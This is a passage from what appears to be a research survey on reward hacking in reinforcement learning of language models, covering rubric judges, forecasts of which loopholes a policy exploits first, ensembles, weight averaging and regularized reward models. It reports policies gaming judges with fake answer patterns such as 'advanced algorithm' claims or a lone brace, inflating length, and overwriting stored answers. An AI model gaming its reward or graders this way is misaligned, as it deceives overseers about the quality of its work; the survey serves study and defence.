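The argument requires a readable model, meaning one whose formula shows a person how a change in the output will change the score. Examples are a rule that compares an answer with a reference and a weighted sum of a few named features. A person can't read a neural network's unnamed weights this way, whether there are 100 million or 100 billion of them, so the argument is not a reason to prefer a network with fewer parameters.

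Designers can also make a large network more readable without shrinking it. A reward model's last layer multiplies internal activations by fixed weights and adds up the results. *IR³* (2026) describes a method that trains a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite those activations as a sum of a few recognizable features. Because the last layer only multiplies and adds, the score then splits into one contribution per feature. People still have to work out what each feature means.

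### What policies did to readable rewards

According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), recent work on reasoning models favours rule-based rewards because of reward hacking. These rewards typically check an answer's correctness, format or length. Learned rewards can be readable too. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) trained a logistic model to distinguish GPT-5.1's answers from a policy's own, then rewarded the policy for answers that resembled GPT-5.1's. The logistic model has 44 terms, made up of eight features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length, and their squares and pairwise products.

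One experiment used this reward, frozen, to train a 3-billion-parameter policy that had already learned to imitate the GPT-5.1 answers. For adult readers, the terms involving only length were 2.57ℓ + 2.75ℓ², where ℓ is the number of tokens divided by 2,048. Both coefficients are positive, so longer answers score higher unless the product terms cancel the effect. During training, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. Through these two terms alone, that growth multiplies the odds the reward model assigns to an answer being GPT-5.1's by about ten. By the end, the reward model scored the policy's answers above real GPT-5.1 answers more than 90% of the time.

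Longer answers were predictable from the coefficients, and two simple remedies worked. Refitting the reward to the policy's recent answers kept answers at about 650 tokens and raised the policy's win rate against the original model from 58% to 86%. Removing length from the features gave a win rate of 84%, even with a frozen reward. But the coefficients don't fully predict the policy's behavior, since answer length changed much less when the policy started from the original model without first imitating GPT-5.1.

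This reward is also harder to interpret than it looks, because its helpfulness and harmlessness scores come from a judge model with 27 billion parameters. Designers can see how much weight helpfulness receives but not which features of a response raise its helpfulness score.

Hand-written rules and checklists have failed in similarly understandable ways. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) rewarded a model for naming the emotions in a recording, using a metric that ignored synonyms. Extra words lowered the score only slightly and could produce more matches, so the policy listed many emotion words until the developers added length penalties. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), research plans became much longer because a long plan is more likely to cover each item on a checklist, so the developers set a strict length limit. *CLARity* (2025) used fixed text patterns to reward consistent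 reasoning. The policy wrote short answers that fitted the patterns, and its accuracy fell by 11.4%.

The cause is obvious from the rule in all three cases, but the developers describe it after seeing the behaviour in training. Explaining a failure in hindsight is weaker evidence that it was predictable than forecasting it would be.

Training on a simple reward doesn't always lead a policy to exploit it. *BLEUBERI* (2025) used BLEU as the reward, a formula that measures how many short word sequences an answer shares with reference answers. Across four benchmarks, its policies did about as well as policies trained with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The easiest way to score well on BLEU is probably to write an answer similar to a good reference. However, this approach needs reference answers, and BLEU agreed poorly with reward models on mathematics, where equivalent answers can look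 different.

A readable rule can also fail by being too strict. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checks of mathematical answers rejected correct ones more often as policies became stronger. A policy gains nothing from these errors, and some of its correct answers get no reward.

### Exploits outside the listed features

A policy can sometimes raise its score without using any feature on the designers' list. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flaws in the reward from flaws in the environment, where the reward may be reasonable but a glitch lets the agent bypass the task. For example, a rule might correctly compare a program's output with a stored answer, but reading the rule would not reveal that the policy can overwrite that answer.

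Rubrics have a similar gap. Anyone can read a rubric's weighted list of criteria, but a language-model judge usually decides whether an answer meets each one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's errors from gaps in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, using either a less accurate judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a more accurate one (gpt-oss-120b), and a panel of three frontier models checked the verdicts. Of the criteria that the less accurate judge newly credited on medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% early in training and 65% later. With the more accurate judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

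The judges made three kinds of error about equally often. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that an answer never stated, or accepted content that was only loosely related. These proportions hardly changed during training or between subjects. They were also nearly the same for both judges, although the weaker one made about seven times as many errors. The weaker judge's kinds of failure were therefore no easier to predict than the stronger judge's.

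A stronger judge could not compensate for criteria missing from the rubrics. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or avoiding unwanted content. When panel members used the rubric to compare answers to medical questions, they preferred the policy trained with the stronger judge to the original on 86% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the original on 78%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. Designers might have predicted this from the rubrics, but only by considering which criteria were missing.

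### Which flaw a policy uses first

Even a complete list of a reward's flaws does not show which ones a policy will exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built known flaws into a reward by adding a bonus for features such as particular words or self-praise. They tested four features on two datasets, and a 4-billion-parameter policy exploited the flaw in six of the eight cases, taking between 68 and 478 steps. Exploitation generally began sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. In the two cases without exploitation, the policy may have produced the feature too rarely to discover the bonus.

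Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this idea into a forecast. For each kind of fake answer, which they call a pattern, they measured two rates before training and defined

exposure = N × (share of the policy's answers that show the pattern) × (the judge's false-positive rate for the pattern),

where N is the number of answers per training step. Exposure is the number of rewarded answers of that kind that the policy should produce per step at the start. Training can reinforce a pattern only when the policy produces it and the judge accepts it, so the pattern with the highest exposure should take over first.

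In one run with 256 answers per step, the judge accepted a claim that theorems prove the answer on 90% of problems. It accepted a claim that an "advanced algorithm" had confirmed the answer on only 61%. But the policy wrote the first claim 0.59% of the time and the second 2.13% of the time. The exposures are

256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4 for the theorem claim, and

256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3 for the algorithm claim.

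The policy exploited the algorithm claim first, although the judge accepted the theorem claim more often.

Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, using judges that compared each answer with a reference. They tracked 14 patterns that contained no real solution, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The policy produced these on its own in only 19 of 174,760 samples, too few for exploitation to begin within a 300-step run.

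The researchers therefore seeded the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, after replacing about a quarter of them with fake answers. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three starting policies. This varied how often the policy produced each pattern without changing the judge's acceptance rate, so the experiment could test whether production rates have a causal effect. The experiment does not show how often such exploits would arise without seeding.

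Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. Exposure correctly identified the first exploited pattern in all 12, compared with 6 for the false-positive rate alone and 2 for the production rate alone. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest production rate. Exposure had a smaller advantage over the false-positive rate in predicting whether a policy would exploit a pattern at all. In the 24 runs used for the main test, exposure ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97% of the time, compared with 94% for the false-positive rate.

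Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin:

step ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03.

Doubling the exposure roughly halves the time, from about 138 steps at an exposure of 2 to about 67 at 4. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took over in the main runs.

In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues seeded only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose the pairs so that exposure predicted a different result from one of its two factors, and they recorded their predictions before training. Exposure predicted the result correctly in all six runs, three of which are shown in the table.

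| Judge | Pattern | Share of policy's answers | Judge accepts | Exposure | Exploited from step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion parameters | "Advanced algorithm" claim | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | 60 |
| | "Theorems" claim | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | never |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Opening brace | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | "Theorems" claim | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | 60 |
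| | Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | never |

The predicted times were less precise. For the first run in the table, the forecast was step 82, with a 90% window from step 44 to step 153.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts before fine-tuning. Easy problems were those it had solved five to seven times. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy. In seven pairs, a pattern took over on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened.

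GRPO's scoring offers an explanation. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer affects the update with a weight of

√( 7(1 − q) / (8q) ).

The vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers on hard problems, which gives a weight of 1.9, and about 65% on easy problems, which gives 0.7. An accepted fake answer therefore had more than twice the effect on hard problems, where real solutions were rare. The two sets of problems also came from different mixes of sources, which could explain part of the difference.

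### Forecasts that don't need a simple scorer

Lyu and colleagues treated the judge as a black box when they measured exposure. They needed a list of patterns and a count of how often the judge accepted each one, but not a readable formula. Their forecast covers only the patterns on that list, so it could miss others that a larger policy finds.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied coding tasks with built-in loopholes. They found that when exploitation became dominant depended on the learning rate, the order of the prompts and the number of samples, as well as the policy's initial rate of exploitation. After fitting a simulator to ten training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter policy, they predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter policy with an average error of 11%. An exposure score calculated from the starting policy and the judge alone may therefore transfer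 poorly between training set-ups.

*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) compared forecasts for simple and learned rewards more directly. It predicted the result of training on a new reward by combining policies already trained on other rewards. When the new reward was a weighted sum of the old ones, the typical error in the predicted gain was 19% to 28% for programmed rewards, such as readability and vocabulary diversity, and 5% to 22% for learned reward models. These results give no sign that simple rewards are more predictable. They don't show that learned rewards are more predictable either, because the two groups differed in the number of rewards combined and in the training method. The paper did not test whether the method predicts unintended effects such as rare exploits.

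### Size and accuracy in the exposure study

In the exposure study, a judge's size didn't predict whether a policy would exploit it. The table shows the judges' accuracy on real answers from the policy, half of which were correct.

| Judge | Parameters | Accuracy | Accepts opening brace | Accepts "Thought process:" | Exploitation on hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify | 0.5 billion | 98.5% | at most 0.4% | at most 0.4% | none |
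| R1-Distill-Verifier | 1.5 billion | 97.9% | 63% | 61% | all three main runs |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 93.3% | 13% | 37% | one of three main runs |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 98.7% | 69% | 86% | both two-pattern runs |

The smallest judge was the most resistant to fake answers, as xVerify models had been in Huang and colleagues' attack tests. The general-purpose 7-billion-parameter judge was slightly more accurate on real answers but accepted fake ones far more often.

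R1-Distill-Verifier, the fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen from the same earlier study, was again more accurate and easier to exploit than the base model. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both models, so differences in the policy can't explain why the more accurate one did worse.

The judges with the shortest lists of flaws included a large one, a newer Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. It accepted a lone brace on 85% of problems but "Thought process:" on only 3%, and it accepted almost no other pattern. A designer could summarize its known weaknesses in one line, although its formula is unreadable. These results come from a narrow task in which every judge had the correct answer, so they may not apply to judges of essays or advice.

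### Patching one flaw at a time

Knowing the next exploit is most useful if blocking it protects the policy's training. Lyu and colleagues tested this by repeating four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two runs, they blocked the pattern the policy had exploited first, and another pattern took over only 10 or 20 steps later than the first one had. In the other two, they blocked the pattern the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. Patching the worst flaw found in a static test may therefore have no effect on what the policy exploits.

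Exposure predicted the first exploited pattern in three of these four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. In the fourth run, exposure pointed to a pattern that the judge accepted 30% of the time. The judge accepted 26% of all the starting policy's answers, so this pattern did little better than average and gained almost nothing from training. Lyu and colleagues suggest refining the score by subtracting this average from the false-positive rate.

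Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In six runs, a second pattern took hold later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, the group's average acceptance rate approaches that pattern's rate. Only a pattern with a higher rate can then gain, provided the policy still produces it. In the 7-billion-parameter judge's run in the table of patterns, "Thought process:" had replaced the opening brace by step 300. A flaw with low starting exposure therefore may not stay harmless.

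*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a proof by Skalse and colleagues that, under a mild condition, any finite set of policies has a useful but imperfect reward that no policy in the set can exploit. But their impossibility result for the full range of policies is closer to real training, which adjusts weights almost continuously. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a more modest guarantee for repeated repairs based on idealized human preferences. Once a repair no longer changes the policy, the policy does at least as well as a trusted reference policy.

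Repairing a rubric can take more than one round. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, had a language model attack rubrics for medical tasks before training. The attacker wrote an answer that was as useless as possible but still scored well. The system then added criteria that separated this answer from an honest one, and the attacker tried again, finding a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases. Among 2,796 rubrics that the attacker had beaten, the honest answer outscored the attacker's in 0.1% of cases before repair and 33% afterwards.

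Partial repairs still helped. A 9-billion-parameter policy scored 42.4% on a clinical benchmark after training with unrepaired rubrics and 53.3% with the full method. Most of the 10.9-point gain came from revising the instructions for writing tasks and rubrics, while the attacks and repairs added 2.7 points.

Patches can also fail because they target the wording of an exploit instead of its mechanism. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) simulated regulators who repeatedly closed loopholes in rules. In simulations of pharmaceutical patents and credit cards, the policy kept the same basic exploit but adapted it to the wording of each patch, so the exploits became subtler.

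Simple scoring may help most by keeping patches effective against new attacks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) attacked benchmarks for AI agents, patched them and attacked them again. The original exploits rarely worked after patching, but only four of the patches cut the success rate of new attacks by more than half. The benchmarks that held up against new attacks isolated the agent from the grader, scored answers by fixed rules and required a structured output format. On such benchmarks, further rounds of patching removed most of the remaining exploits.

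## Ensembles and regularization: robustness without a larger model

Designers use ensembles and regularization to try to make the whole score harder to exploit without enlarging the reward model, whereas patches fix one flaw at a time. These methods also help separate the causes of exploitation. Combining several reward models of the same size can remove errors that differ between them, but not errors they share. Regularization changes the function a reward model computes without changing its parameter count.

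### Three ways to combine scores

An ensemble scores an answer y with k reward models and combines the scores r₁(y), …, r_k(y) into one. The three usual rules are

mean: M(y) = (1/k) · Σ rᵢ(y),

worst case: the lowest of r₁(y), …, r_k(y), and

variance-penalized: M(y) − λ · (1/k) · Σ (rᵢ(y) − M(y))²,

where λ sets how strongly disagreement lowers the score. The last two rules are conservative, because an answer needs support from every model to score well.

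In the following example, three models score three answers, and λ is 0.5.

| Answer | True value | Three scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2 | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Fools one model | 0 | 6.0, 0.6, 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.3 | −1.1 |
| Fools all three | 0 | 3.0, 3.2, 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the sound one because a single model overrates it so much. Both conservative rules correct this. But all three rules rank the third answer first, because the models agree about it and so there is no disagreement to reveal the error.

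Averaging has the same limit when the errors are small and random. Suppose each model's error has a shared part with variance S and a separate part with variance D. The mean of k models then has an error variance of S + D/k. In the earlier best-of-1,000 example, one reward model with a noise variance of 1 picked answers worth 2.29 on average. Averaging five such models would raise this to 2.96 if their errors were fully independent, but only to 2.56 if half the variance were shared. With half the variance shared, adding more models could not raise the figure above 2.65.

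### Ensembles in a gold-model experiment

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models in a version of the 2022 gold-model experiment. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and the proxies 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The members of each ensemble trained on the same 46,000 comparisons with the same settings and differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. Because human annotators agree with one another only 60% to 75% of the time, the researchers also trained ensembles on a copy of the data with 25% of the labels flipped.

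With 44-million-parameter reward models and best-of-12,500 sampling, ensembles reached gold scores about 30% higher on average than single models. The advantage grew to about 75% when some labels were flipped. The two conservative rules showed no overoptimization with or without this noise, but averaging the members' scores led to overoptimization when labels were noisy. Averaging therefore accounted for much of the gain, and the conservative rules mattered most when the members could memorize label noise.

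The ensembles were less effective under reinforcement learning, where the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but prevented it only with a small KL penalty (strength 0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered the policy's quality.

With noisy labels, the variance between the ensemble members' scores grew about 2.5-fold while a policy trained on their mean score, so the policy was moving towards answers that only some members overrated. When the score included a variance penalty, the variance grew by only about 20%.

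These gains came on top of the gains from larger models. With noisy labels and best-of-n, the variance-penalized ensemble beat single models of the same size on 61% of prompts at 7 million parameters, 58% at 44 million and 74% at 1.3 billion. In reinforcement learning, the figures were 59%, 63% and 63%. The ensemble's advantage did not shrink with size, whereas it should have if random differences between training runs were the main cause of exploitation in small models but not in large ones. But an ensemble of five has five times as many parameters as one of its members, so these figures don't show whether one larger model would make better use of the same resources.

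Designers could not have got the same benefit by picking the ensemble member with the lowest loss on test comparisons. In one set of five, the only model that did not overoptimize had the highest loss.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports a more recent experiment, in which researchers trained reward models of two sizes on human comparisons with some labels swapped. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average score difference between chosen and rejected answers in a DeBERTa model. The same drop took 33% in the larger Gemma-2-2B. This counts against the idea that contradictory labels do more harm to models with more capacity, although the two models also differ in architecture and pretraining.

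Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. Random labelling mistakes can therefore push reward models towards the same preference for longer answers, and averaging the scores of an ensemble cannot remove a bias that all its members share.

### Exploits that every member rewards

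Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) tested ensembles on human preferences instead of labels from a gold model. They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five runs used different random seeds, which also changed the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model into five reward models, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

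On ordinary test comparisons, the 25 models were usually within a percentage point of one another in accuracy, but they still disagreed about which answer was best. Given 16 summaries of a Reddit post, two 3-billion-parameter models chose the same one 40% of the time if they came from different pretraining runs and 57% of the time if they came from the same run. Models that share their pretraining thus share more of their errors, so averaging them in an ensemble removes fewer errors.

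The policy results match this. When single 3-billion-parameter reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time, as scored by a reward model built on the largest T5 and trained on the same preferences. The rate was 87.3% for ensembles of five models with different fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% for ensembles of five from different pretraining runs. In reinforcement learning, ensembles from different pretraining runs also led to overoptimization least often.

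Ensembles did not end exploitation, though. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which trained policies differed sharply from both the starting policy and the human-preferred answers, using ensembles of 770-million-parameter models from different pretraining runs:

- A chat policy wrote about half its answers as lists. Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, and annotators had not favoured them.
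- A summarizing policy doubled the length of its summaries and copied passages about twice as long from the original posts.
- A policy trained to be factual wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, since a vague summary is less likely to contain a mistake.

Policies trained against single ensemble members mostly drifted in the same directions. *Helping or Herding?* explains that ensembles express uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the training data. For instance, if five straight lines were fitted to different samples in the earlier example about detail, their slopes would differ slightly, but all five would keep rising long after extra detail had begun to do harm.

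This also explains why conservative rules gained little here. The mean usually did as well as the variance penalty or better, and the worst-case rule did worse than the alternatives overall. If every member rewards the surviving exploits, penalizing disagreement does not prevent them.

The two studies differ most in their labels. Random flips favour no particular feature, so each model memorizes them differently and an ensemble can cancel much of the resulting error. Models trained on human preferences can all learn the same bias, because those preferences consistently favour certain features. The gold-model experiment therefore probably overstates how much ensembles help with human data.

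### Five small models or one large one?

The scores in Eisenstein and colleagues' paper allow a rough comparison between ensembles and larger single models, although they did not set out to make one. Five 770-million-parameter models have about 28% more parameters in total than one 3-billion-parameter model, and five 220-million-parameter models have about 43% more than one 770-million-parameter model. The table gives win rates over the starting policy for best-of-n, and the evaluator's average score for reinforcement learning at whichever KL penalty worked best. The ensembles average their members' scores.

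| Reward models | Summaries, best-of-64 | Chat, best-of-32 | Summaries, reinforcement learning | Chat, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of 220 million, different pretraining | 72.1% | 75.2% | −0.34 | 1.75 |
| One of 770 million | 79.2% | 75.9% | 1.51 | 1.83 |
| Five of 770 million, same pretraining | 81.4% | 77.6% | 1.66 | 2.20 |
| Five of 770 million, different pretraining | 85.0% | 79.2% | 2.04 | 2.29 |
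| One of 3 billion | 85.3% | 77.9% | 1.73 | 2.32 |

The five smallest models together did worse than one 770-million-parameter model on every measure, and much worse on summaries. They probably lacked something the task required that averaging could not supply. Five 770-million-parameter models from different pretraining runs did about as well as one 3-billion-parameter model, except in reinforcement learning on summaries, where they did clearly better. Five models of the same size that shared a pretraining run fell slightly or clearly behind on all four measures.

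An ensemble can therefore replace a larger model if its members are good enough and different enough. Making them different enough took five pretraining runs, whereas most developers start from a single pretrained model. The evaluator may also have favoured the 3-billion-parameter model, which came from the evaluator's own family and was closest to it in size.

Developers have tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) tested ensembles of three reward models, including one whose members share a language model and differ only in small sets of added weights (LoRA). The LoRA ensemble did as well as three full models in best-of-n sampling. The full ensemble needed too much memory to run in reinforcement learning. According to an overview in *UMM-RM* (2025), LoRA ensembles resist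 exploitation better than ensembles that share everything except the final layer. Some newer designs put several specialized subnetworks inside one reward model, but choosing between them for each input generally makes scoring slower.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained model with slightly different settings, then average their corresponding weights to make a single model. This model is the same size as each original and takes only as much compute to run as one of them, rather than all of them.

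Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces a useless network. It works here because shared pretraining keeps the fine-tuned models' weights close together. In tests on summaries, a model with weights interpolated between two others was at least as accurate as interpolating their accuracies would predict. But the need for shared pretraining rules out combining models from different pretraining runs, which gave ensembles their largest gains.

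Weight averaging also relies less than score averaging on features that few training runs learn. In a simplified two-layer model, Ramé and colleagues suppose that each run learns feature j with probability pⱼ. With many runs, averaging scores gives the feature a weight proportional to pⱼ, while averaging weights gives it a weight proportional to pⱼ², because both layers must have learned to use the feature. If 90% of runs learn one feature and 10% learn another, the first counts 9 times as much as the second when scores are averaged and 81 times as much when weights are averaged. The weight-averaged model thus behaves like a simpler function that relies on what nearly all the runs learned.

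Averaging the weights of several runs should reduce memorization, since each run memorizes mistakes differently. In a test with 25% of the training labels swapped, the weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the swapped labels than a score-averaging ensemble did. Its advantage on other data grew as that data became less like the training set.

In a reinforcement learning experiment, a much larger language model preferred a policy trained with six averaged reward models to one trained with the best single model in 79.4% of comparisons. Averaging ten models delayed exploitation further but did not raise the policy's peak quality, perhaps because the last four models were less accurate. Score-averaging ensembles did worse, but they were limited to two models each to save computing resources.

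A feature that every run learns has pⱼ = 1, so it keeps its full weight in the average, while features that only some runs learn lose weight. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that if each reward model relies mainly on length, the average probably will too.

### Penalizing the inputs a model overrates

Averaging leaves shared extrapolation errors in place. Conservative objective models deal with them by lowering the model's scores away from the training data. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, developed them for problems such as designing proteins or robots, where designers have a fixed set of measured designs and cannot test new ones. Training repeats four steps:

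1. Take a design from the data.
2. Change it in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the current model's score. The researchers used 50 steps.
3. Adjust the model's weights to lower its score for the resulting design, raise its score for the original one and fit the measured values.
4. Return to step 1 with the adjusted model.

The second step finds the inputs that an optimizer would find, which the model is likely to overrate. With f(x) for the model's score and y for the measured value, the loss is

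½ · average of (f(x) − y)² over the data + κ · [ average f over the designs found − average f over the data ],

where κ is the strength of the penalty. Without the last term, which rewards high scores on the data, the model would tend to underrate everything.

The straight-line model of detail shows what κ does. The true value is x − x²/4, the training answers lie between 0 and 1, and the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.75. Suppose each of the 50 steps moves x by 0.16 times the slope w, so that the search moves every answer by 8w. If each update treats the answers found as fixed, the slope settles at

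w = 0.75 · V / (V + 8κ),

where V = 1/12 is the variance of x in the training data. After training, an optimizer starts from the best training answer, at x = 1 with a true value of 0.75, and takes 50 steps.

| Penalty κ | Slope | x reached | Score there | True value there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 7.0 | 5.3 | −5.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 4.1 | 1.8 | −0.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

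If the penalty is too small, the model still scores distant answers too high, and the optimizer ends at a worse answer than it started with. If it is too large, the score is nearly flat and the optimizer hardly moves, missing most of the available improvement. At κ = 0.05, the optimizer happens to stop near the true peak, and the model scores that answer below its true value.

The protection covers only the range that the search reached in training. With κ = 0.05 and 500 steps instead of 50, the optimizer would reach x = 11.3, where the true value is about −21. Trabucco and colleagues therefore run the final optimization for as many steps as the search in training. They also set the penalty indirectly, by limiting how far the average score of the designs found may exceed that of the data. One limit worked for all their continuous problems and another for all their discrete ones.

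A straight line can only give lower scores far from the data if the whole line is flattened, so making it more cautious also makes it simpler. A neural network can keep its slope near the data and bend downwards further out, which makes its function more complicated. Conservative training may therefore benefit from extra capacity, much as adversarial training does for image classifiers. The networks in these experiments were small, with two hidden layers of 2,048 units. They gave the best result on four of seven design problems and did 1.16 times as well overall as the best earlier method.

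### Adversarial training of reward models

Adversarial training applies the same loop to text. Searching for adversarial examples is harder in text because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* uses a policy as the attacker. Reward models have different weaknesses, so a developer who changes the reward model probably has to repeat the search.

The protection can also be narrow, since word replacements still fooled the reward model that Tamber and colleagues had trained this way. Adversarial training improves the data more than it simplifies the learned function, because it adds kinds of examples that the original comparisons did not cover. The retrained verifiers in the prover–verifier experiments benefited similarly, but there the known answers ensured that the new examples were labeled correctly.

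Without such answers, a person or another model has to judge which of the attacker's outputs are bad. If a model does this, the reward model can learn that model's mistakes. Wang and colleagues' survey warns that policies and evaluators that keep adapting to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

### Restricting what the score can depend on

A different kind of regularization limits the information that reaches the score. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, add an information bottleneck, a narrow internal summary S through which all information about the answers must pass. If X is the pair of answers and Y is the annotator's choice, training maximizes

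I(S; Y) − b · I(X; S | Y).

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity gives about another, and b is the strength of the bottleneck. The first term rewards a summary that predicts the choice, and the second penalizes any other information about the answers in the summary.

In practice, the reward model describes each feature of the summary by a mean m and a standard deviation s, draws a random value from that normal distribution and computes the score from the values drawn. The charge for each feature is b times

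½ · (m² + s² − 1 − log s²).

A feature with m = 0 and s = 1 for every answer carries no information and adds no penalty. A feature that records some property precisely, with m = 2 and s = 0.1, adds a penalty of 3.8b. Training keeps such a feature only if it improves the predicted choices by more than that. The bottleneck should therefore remove incidental features that barely help prediction. It should keep length if annotators really did tend to choose longer answers, because length then improves prediction by more than its penalty.

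Miao and colleagues trained reward models on human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, used them to train policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers. The table shows how often a Llama 2 policy trained with the bottleneck beat or lost to policies trained in other ways; the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Opponent's reward model | Helpfulness: won / lost | Harmlessness: won / lost |
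|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.5% / 13.9% | 63.6% / 7.6% |
| Standard, with KL penalty | 64.4% / 9.9% | 34.9% / 28.4% |
| Ensemble, mean | 49.2% / 15.3% | 54.3% / 11.8% |
| Ensemble, worst case | 44.0% / 17.7% | 49.1% / 16.3% |
| Ensemble, variance-penalized | 48.7% / 15.6% | 53.6% / 13.1% |
| Weight-averaged | 61.1% / 12.3% | 56.5% / 10.9% |

The bottleneck beat every ensemble, although it uses only one reward model. The ensembles held up better than the standard model, as in the earlier studies. Weight averaging did not, losing to the bottleneck on helpfulness slightly more often than the standard model did. The best rule for combining scores depended on the policy. The worst-case rule did best against the bottleneck with Llama 2, but the mean did better on helpfulness with Mistral and Qwen2.5 policies.

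A KL penalty nearly closed the gap on harmlessness. With Qwen2.5, the standard model with the penalty won more comparisons than it lost (37.8% to 29.7%). But the penalty did not help the standard Llama 2 policy against the bottleneck on helpfulness. Staying close to the starting policy may be enough to avoid strange refusals, but it also prevents real improvements.

The bottleneck can also help detect and penalize exploits. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that GPT-4 labelled as exploits had internal summaries far from those of the starting policy's answers. Ordinary answers from the trained policy did not, and this pattern did not appear in standard reward models. Miao and colleagues measure how far apart the summaries are with the Mahalanobis distance, which scales distance in each direction by the usual spread in that direction. If one feature normally varies by 1 and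 another by 0.1, a shift of 0.5 counts as half a unit in the first and five units in the second. They subtract a multiple of this distance from the reward, so the policy loses reward for answers with unusual summaries, but not for unusual wording alone.

*HARVE* restricts the score more directly, by editing a finished reward model's output layer. For each known kind of exploit, it collects the pairs in which the reward model preferred the flawed answer, and adds up the differences between the hidden states of the flawed and good answers. The sum gives a direction that separates the two. If w holds the weights of the output layer and P projects onto all such directions, the edited weights are

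w − a · Pw,

where a is the strength of the edit. At a = 1, moving an answer's hidden state along one of these directions no longer changes its score. No retraining is necessary, and the edited model runs as fast as before.

The edit can also reduce the reward for real quality. Suppose the weights are (2, 1) and the exploit's direction is (0.6, 0.8). Before the edit, moving three units in that direction raises the score by 6. The full edit changes the weights to (0.8, −0.6), so the same move adds nothing. But if the first coordinate measures real quality, a unit of quality now adds only 0.8 to the score instead of 2. An edit is therefore safe only to the extent that exploits and quality lie in different directions. Like a patch, it also covers only the exploits in its examples.

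### A simpler function, caution or better data?

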